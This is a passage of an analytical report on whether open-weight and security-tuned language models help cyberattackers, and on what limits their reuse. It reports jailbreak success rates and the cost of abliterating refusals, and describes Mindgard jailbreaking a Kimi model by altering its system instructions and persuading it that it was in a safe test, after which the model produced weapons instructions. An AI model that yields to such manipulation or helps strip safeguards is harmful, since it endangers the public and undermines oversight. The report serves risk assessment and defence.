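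GLM-5.3's refusals offer little protection, since Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, and that it outperformed GLM-5.2 in their preliminary tests.

These models are the alternatives to compare an open security model with. GLM-5.2 is roughly a hundred times the size of Cisco's chat model or Deep Hat V1, both built from general models released in 2024.

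### Does security tuning make a small model better at attacking?

The most direct evidence on a small security model comes from Cybench, where version 3 of WhiteRabbitNeo scored 5%, or two of the test's 40 hacking challenges.

That score measures the finished model, not what Kindo's training added. To measure the addition, someone would have to test the Qwen model that Kindo started from on the same challenges, with the same software and number of attempts. Even then, 40 challenges would be too few, because if the original model had solved one, the one-challenge difference could easily be luck.

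Builders more often publish scores on multiple-choice tests of security knowledge, which are poor measures of the ability to attack. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did well on CyberMetric before any security training, so a small general model already has most of the knowledge the test covers. These tests also include the correct answer among the options, whereas an attacker's model has to produce a command that works on a particular machine, read the error message when it fails, and decide what to try next.

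Small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. The chance of completing it is the chance of completing one step, multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that completes 90% of steps on the first try has a 12% chance of finishing a 20-step attack. If it also notices its failures and succeeds in 90% of second tries, it completes 99% of steps, and its chance of finishing rises to 82% without any new security knowledge. Real steps differ in difficulty and a failed one may alert the defenders, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why the ability to recover from mistakes can matter more than a few points on a quiz.

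Some of that ability can come from a harness, a program that lets a model run commands, see the results and try again. Iozzo found in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that a good harness closed most of the performance gap between open-weight models and Anthropic's Opus on harder bug-finding tasks. Anyone can use the same harness with a general model or a security model, so it gives the security model no advantage.

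Training can also make a large difference. Iozzo found that GLM-5.1 matched Opus across the board, while GLM-5, which has the same base model, did less well. The improvement must therefore have come from post-training, though not necessarily from training on security.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai may have changed other things between the two versions, but the result suggests that security training can add real attacking skill.

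The small open security models learned mostly from text such as web pages and question-answer pairs. A model can learn from such text what an exploit is and how people usually write one, but it gets little practice at carrying out an attack and finding out that it has failed. Cisco's reasoning model is a partial exception because its reinforcement learning included cybersecurity problems, but solving a set problem differs from working inside an unfamiliar network.

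Practice might also help a small model less than a large one, which has more general ability to build on. *deepseek v4 thinks different* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general-purpose model that can work autonomously, did not complete a full exploit in any scenario of a private penetration-testing benchmark. This suggests that the ability to work autonomously is not enough, but one result from one model without special security training does not rule out a small model that is good at attacking.

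Small models do better at recognizing flaws. The security company AISLE gave small open-weight models some of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview, and the models could detect them, according to a blog post, *Everything an AI Knows about another AI* (2026). The flaws were already public by then, and it is easier to recognize a flaw in code known to contain one than to find it among millions of harmless lines. Turning a flaw into a working attack is harder still. Small models may therefore help an attacker check a suspected flaw long before they can carry out a whole break-in.

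### Where a small model has an advantage

A small model's clearest advantage is that it runs on ordinary hardware. A weight usually takes up two bytes of memory in the original release. Compressed versions use one byte or half a byte, with some loss of quality. The memory needed for the weights alone is therefore roughly:

| Model | Weights | At one byte each | At half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
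| Deep Hat V1 | 7 billion | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Cisco's chat model | 8 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 320 GB | 160 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 377 GB |

Both small models fit on a good laptop. The GLM models need a server with several data-center processors, or a very unusual home computer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the size of Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3.

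Tom's Hardware argues that the cost of hardware may be the biggest obstacle for would-be attackers. It suggests running GLM-5.3 on eight Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. It calculates that generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422.

This probably overstates the price of an attack. In one of Anthropic's experiments, GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Tom's Hardware estimates that this paid for 100 to 300 million tokens. A model writing 100 tokens a second produces only about 2.9 million in eight hours, so most of the tokens were probably text that the model read, such as code and the earlier steps of its own work. Models read much faster than they write. Eight hours on the rented processors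 would cost about $243, which is twelve times the price of the hosted service but an amount many criminals could easily afford.

The cost of hardware is therefore less of a barrier to someone willing to rent it, but renting requires an account with a company that may keep payment records. Someone who runs Deep Hat on a laptop needs no account and, after the download, no internet connection.

### A novice

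A novice attacker who has never broken into anything cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Deep Hat may answer every question in full and still give a command for the wrong version of a program. An experienced tester would notice and correct the mistake, but a novice may paste in the command, see an error and give up.

Deep Hat's willingness to answer adds little for attackers if other models answer too. A novice who claims to have permission, as the attackers in the Talos report did, can usually get help from a hosted model that is much better at explaining errors. Many hosted assistants have free versions, so the cost is similar, and they usually respond faster than a model running on a laptop.

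Deep Hat offers more secrecy than a hosted service because no provider can read the questions. This could embolden someone who is afraid to ask them on a hosted service. But a novice who attacks a real system will probably leave behind network addresses, purchases or boastful messages, and using a private model hides none of these.

Models such as GLM-5.3 could help a novice much more, because they can carry out several steps alone. But Anthropic's figures for human effort come from experts. The researcher in the Flash experiment spent only 20 minutes on it but supplied information about two flaws for the model to combine. A novice might not know which flaws to choose, or what to do when an exploit that worked in a test failed against a real computer. The experiments show that experts now need much less time, but not that beginners can do without expertise.

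### A working criminal

Working criminals already make money from fraud, stolen passwords or ransomware, mostly using methods that other people developed. They can correct a small model's mistakes and could use it for many routine jobs, such as writing messages, adapting scripts and searching stolen files.

Running an open model locally saves an attacker little money on work such as writing phishing messages. Suppose a criminal wants 10,000 messages of 300 tokens each, or three million tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, a hosted model would cost $6. Running a local model on a laptop at 30 tokens a second would save that $6 but take longer, about 28 hours.

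Secrecy and reliability, which the forum users in ReliaQuest's research wanted, are better reasons for attackers to use an open security model. An attacker who runs the model locally doesn't risk a provider closing the account halfway through a fraud, and can sort through stolen documents without sending them to a company that might recognize them.

Little of this requires security tuning. A general uncensored model of the same size can write a phishing message about as well as Deep Hat, and perhaps better, because Deep Hat's builders concentrated on technical subjects. Security training is more likely to help with technical tasks, such as explaining the output of a network scan or adapting an old exploit to a new target. It might save a criminal some time there compared with an untuned model of the same size, but no published test measures how much.

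Even a small improvement could matter to a criminal who contacts people in bulk. In a hypothetical campaign that reaches 10,000 people, better messages that raise the response rate from 1.0% to 1.1% would lead to ten more victims. This increase would count as the security model's uplift only if a general model could not have improved the messages just as much.

Some criminals are already interested in larger models. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. A criminal who can use GLM-5.2 for a few dollars has little reason to turn to Deep Hat for an exploit, but might keep a small model for work that has to stay private.

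### A skilled team

A skilled team, such as a state hacking group, can find flaws and write exploits without AI. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers without advanced models can already find many of the bugs those models discover. A model mainly helps such a team work faster. An expert who spends 20 minutes directing a model instead of days writing an exploit can attack more targets.

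Only a strong model saves that much time. A model that solves two of 40 Cybench challenges is unlikely to get far with a problem that is hard for the team, and the team would also spend time checking for its mistakes. A small model could still handle simple tasks, such as summarizing captured files on a machine with no internet connection.

The privacy of running a small model locally also matters less to a team with money. A state can buy eight H200 processors and run GLM-5.3 on its own premises, which gives it the same privacy and a far more capable model. Removing the refusals is also affordable. Anthropic used 2,200 hours of processor time, worth about $4,400, to abliterate GLM-5.3-Flash, and other developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

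A team might gain by using models together. *deepseek v4 thinks different* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was not much better than existing open models on its own, but that combining it with GLM-5.1 materially increased what open models could do. Presumably each succeeded at some tasks where the other failed. A small security model could in principle fill a gap in the same way, though two models of similar strength are more likely to complement each other than a strong one and a much weaker one.

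### Is the concern about small models misplaced?

On success rates alone, attackers have little reason to choose Deep Hat or Foundation-Sec. For finding flaws and building exploits, GLM-5.3 is far stronger, costs little to use and complies after simple tricks. For phishing and fraud, an ordinary uncensored model works about as well. For basic questions about hacking, hosted assistants often answer anyone who claims to have permission. If builders withdrew every small security model, most attackers would hardly notice, while some defenders would lose a tool that keeps their data in-house.

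The argument is less convincing on secrecy. Running GLM-5.3 requires an expensive machine, a rented server or a hosted service, and the company providing the server or service might keep records or cut off access. A seven-billion-weight model can run on the attacker's laptop, or even on a victim's computer, without involving an outside provider. Small models in general have this advantage, so a security-tuned one adds to it only if it does something useful that other models of its size cannot.

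The difference in size may also shrink. Flash has less than half as many weights as GLM-5.2, yet it built a working exploit from two known flaws. If developers keep fitting more skill into fewer weights, someone may eventually publish a model that can run on a laptop and carry out attacks competently. That model could as easily be a general coding model as a security one.

The training data and methods could have a longer-lasting effect than the small models themselves. Fine-tuning a model such as GLM-5.3 on the public Primus or RedSage data would probably bring only a modest gain, because the model must already have learned much of the same public material and attackers can remove its refusals without this data. Records of complete attacks, including the commands, failures and corrections, would be more useful because they are closer to the practice that Z.ai gave its model. Publishing such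 records, or a training environment that rewards successful break-ins, could help attackers more than releasing another seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about hacking.

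## What can limit offensive reuse once the weights are public?

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that protection for open models has to come mainly from steps before release and from people other than the builder, because builders lose control of a model once its weights are public. The safety organization Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

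### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Fine-tuning can quickly remove a refusal because the weights still contain the knowledge that the refusal withheld. If a model never learned that knowledge, an attacker has to teach it first.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They searched the training documents for terms such as "pathogen", and their strictest filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects.

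The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

By a rough calculation, one data-center processor could train a model of this size on 300 million tokens in less than a day. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, since the datasets and tests that their biology material came from cost more than $200,000 to produce.

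Material on hacking is easier to find than material on biology. Trend Micro trained Primus on about 2.8 billion tokens of security text and published its datasets. Much of that text is defensive, but free collections such as Metasploit contain working exploits. Restoring hacking knowledge to a model trained without it would therefore probably be easier than restoring biology knowledge.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. But none of their defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A hacker could similarly supply a public description of a vulnerability.

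#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI filtered training material to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed security text from its data for mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, and vulnerability research from the tasks the model practiced during reinforcement learning. It kept general programming.

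The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5%. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the precautions doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%, but K3.1 Pro still completed about nine tasks for every ten that the other version did.

The model also outperformed its predecessor, so an attacker who upgrades still becomes more capable. This is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If a stronger model already exists, a new version can be much better at hacking than the previous one without extending that frontier.

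Moonshot's scores compare two finished models, so they don't measure how easily someone could restore the lost skill by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on exploits. Few people have the hardware to retrain a model with about three trillion weights, but Tse and colleagues point out that one well-equipped group can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. A group that restored the lost skill could publish its model in the same way.

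The filter probably removed so little because exploitation depends on skills that any good coding model needs, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why a program crashed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply. Hacking ability seems to fall between the two.

#### What a security model can leave out

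Builders of security-tuned models can only partly rely on filtering training data. Cisco and Kindo started from models that Meta and Alibaba had already trained, so they could not choose the original data. These builders also want to add much of the text that a filter like Moonshot's removes.

They can still be selective about what they add. Tencent, another Chinese company, announced a model called Hy4 in November 2026. The company kept training material on finding and fixing software flaws but left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses, according to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. A shorter Reuters version with the same title also lists reverse engineering among the omissions. Tencent says its security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users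 break into software.

Tencent's choices suit an assistant for programmers better than a model for a security team. Analysts study malware by reverse engineering it, which means working out what a program does without its source code. A model with no training on reverse engineering would probably have been less useful to Hugging Face's investigators, and the loss would be even greater for a red team.

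A narrower filter could keep explanations and remove working attack code. For malware that survives a restart, it could keep descriptions of the technique and instructions for detecting and removing the malware, but discard working source code. For a known vulnerability, it could keep the public warning and the repaired code but discard the exploit.

It isn't clear how much protection would come from filtering working attack code out of the training data. Repaired code shows where the flaw was, and a capable coding model may be able to work out an attack from it. The only evidence here on how model size affects such filtering comes from another field. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to three billion weights trained without viral proteins, and the larger models tended to lose more of their ability to model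 viruses. That is the opposite of what one might expect, since a small model has less general ability to make up for missing examples. No builder of open security models appears to have compared versions trained with and without working attack code.

### Deciding who gets the weights

Before release, a builder can test how useful the model would be to an attacker. *CyberDualEval* (2026) proposes using such tests to decide whether a model is ready. It focuses on how much more work it would take to turn a model's answer into a harmful capability. Such a test distinguishes a vague outline of an attack from a working exploit, which a count of refusals does not.

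Tse and colleagues add that developers of open models should remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for misuse before they test it, since a determined attacker will do the same. Most safety tests published by builders of open security models cover only the model as released.

The results would place a model in one of three zones in Tse and colleagues' framework. In the green zone, the risk remains acceptable even after someone alters the model, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues recommend light measures for models well below the frontier, which would include the current security models with seven or eight billion weights.

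Gated downloads require users to identify themselves and accept terms before they get the weights, and some builders also approve each request. Gating can discourage casual misuse and give the builder a list of recipients. But it depends on the cooperation of the hosting site and, more importantly, of every recipient, since any one of them can defeat it by sharing the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone shared the weights publicly.

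Staged release gives defenders a head start. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. It also warned organizations about vulnerabilities before the release, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

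Repairs made during the staged release of GLM-5.3 keep protecting people after the developer has lost control of the model, but they help only organizations that install them. The staged release also did not stop other developers from publishing altered versions of the model within days.

A builder keeps full control of a model only if it doesn't publish the weights. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and Kindo did the same with Deep Hat v2.

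### Licenses and use policies

A license can influence a company that wants to stay within the law, but someone already risking prison for breaking into computers is unlikely to worry about breaching one.

The builder of a model could enforce its license, and the developer of the starting model could enforce its own terms, as Cisco and Meta could for Cisco's chat model. Either company would first have to find out who had misused a private copy and prove which model that person had used. A court might also have to decide whether copyright protects model weights, an unsettled question.

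No builder appears to have publicly enforced a license against someone who used downloaded weights in a cyberattack. The closest cases involve unauthorized copying and the misuse of hosted models. After the LLaMA leak, Meta used a copyright complaint to get a program for downloading the weights removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. In late 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen access keys to get around the safeguards on AI models that Microsoft hosted. Microsoft could trace that activity because it took place on the company's own service.

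A license also doesn't change what a model will do. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a restrictive license, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The Decoder reports that the model still helped government testers develop exploits.

### Controls on a company's own copy

A company that runs an open model for its staff can still add a guard model, a fixed system prompt and logging. It should also limit who can edit the system prompt. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security company Mindgard jailbroke an earlier Kimi model by interfering with its system instructions and convincing it that it was in a safe test environment. The model then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons.

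Such controls help against dishonest employees and stolen accounts, but not against a stranger with a private copy.

### Hosting sites

Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model or restrict access to it without the builder's consent. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board.

A security model such as Deep Hat is harder to judge, because a red team can use it lawfully. Hugging Face evidently allows people to publish models with their refusals removed. CBS News found more than 8,000 models there by searching for "abliterated".

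A site that wanted to ban a particular model would also have to recognize altered copies under other names. Developers can embed a fingerprint, a hidden signal that identifies a model and its derivatives, but Tse and colleagues warn that these signals are harder to preserve when anyone can change the weights. A ban would mainly affect people who rely on the site's search page, since an experienced criminal could get a copy elsewhere.

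### Law

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, whichever tool the intruder uses, so computer-misuse law already covers attacks made with an open model. But the police have to identify the attacker, who may live in a country that will not cooperate.

Some laws also apply to people who supply the tools. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer offense. German law bans making or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit such offenses, but the country's constitutional court held in 2009 that a dual-use program is not banned merely because it is suitable for attacks. A developer who publishes a model for authorized testing would probably not break the German law, but one who advertised the same model to criminals might.

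#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and someone who modifies such a model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this usually happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Security training uses far less computing power than this threshold. Cisco collected about 5.1 billion tokens for its first security model, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion. For models of the same size, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so one pass over Cisco's data would take about 0.03% of the computing power used in the original training, or a thousandth of the threshold.

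This threshold depends on how much computing power a modification uses, not on what the modification does. Someone could train away all of a model's refusals and stay far below it.

#### China's draft export controls

China's draft rules address hacking tools more directly. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. The Ministry of Commerce's explanation, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), lists a ban on exporting technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would be restricted, so exporters would need a license. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that vulnerability discovery can serve both defense and attack.

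China's draft AI export controls may do little to stop the release of open models. The ministry plans to license open-source AI automatically, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that companies could export it once they had registered. Technology that is already public and hosted access to Chinese models would be exempt. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that can also write malware would count as banned technology.

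The draft also covers large models in general. One threshold is two trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and small security models are all far below it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

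Exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies while the ministries consider the draft, but this has not stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed their releases within a week of the announcement, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

Ding and Anderson link the reduced hacking ability of recent Chinese models to the draft rules. But Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro only about a week after the draft appeared, so Moonshot must have started filtering the training data earlier. It may still have expected the rules, since the ministry says it consulted major companies in advance.

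### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They acknowledged that the models carry "real and distinct risks" but, according to CBS News, argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible and let more people find and fix vulnerabilities. They also argued that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use.

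Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2 supports the argument about defense. Tse and colleagues add that outside researchers can examine an open model's weights and test the developer's claims about it.

Critics reply that safeguards on open models don't last. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that people can bypass them and called them "effectively meaningless". Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite was at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells processors that run open ones.

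The critics are right that people can remove refusals from a downloaded model at modest cost. Cappos's description fits filtered training data less well, because an attacker then has to teach the model what was left out. But weak safeguards don't establish that open models do more harm than good. That depends on how much the models help attackers beyond the tools they already have, and on how much they help defenders. Attackers do use open-weight model families. Ding and Anderson mention that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike linked DeepSeek's model to attacks on organizations in 14 countries.

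The companies' argument about defense supports publishing strong general models more than small security models. It also conflicts with strict filtering, because the companies want defenders to be able to simulate attacks, and a model that has learned nothing about attacking will be poor at that.

Moonshot and Tencent are reducing their models' attack skills while committing to open weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though "not perfect".

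### Open release and vetted access compared

Vetted access programs such as OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Glasswing offer defenders a strong model without publishing its weights.

| | Open release | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Anyone with suitable hardware | Approved applicants |
| Privacy | Data can stay on the user's machines | The provider receives the data |
| Accountability | No central record of use | The provider can keep records and close accounts |
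| Leakage | Public from the start, with no recall | Jailbreaks, shared accounts and copying of outputs |

Vetted access can help the defenders it reaches. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied Glasswing and found that companies with access disclosed more software vulnerabilities, with no detectable decline in quality or delay in fixes. Other companies and independent researchers could not use the model. This may let the chosen companies outpace independent researchers, who might then move to other work. More disclosures could also give attackers more information about vulnerabilities that some organizations have not yet fixed.

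Defenders can use an openly released model without anyone's approval, but few volunteers or small firms could afford the hardware to run one as large as GLM-5.3.

Vetted access offers more accountability than a local copy but less privacy. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

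Safeguards on closed models can also fail. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable that exposed the hacking ability of Mythos, its more restricted counterpart. The US government then temporarily imposed export controls on both models. Such controls could cut off access for defenders who depend on a hosted model.

Other developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Fortune reports that Anthropic has accused five Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, of doing this without permission. If a developer then publishes its model's weights, the copied abilities become public. A criminal may instead buy an approved user's account to the closed model.

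A provider can close a stolen account or block a jailbreak once it finds out. Distillation is harder to undo, because the copied abilities are in another company's model.
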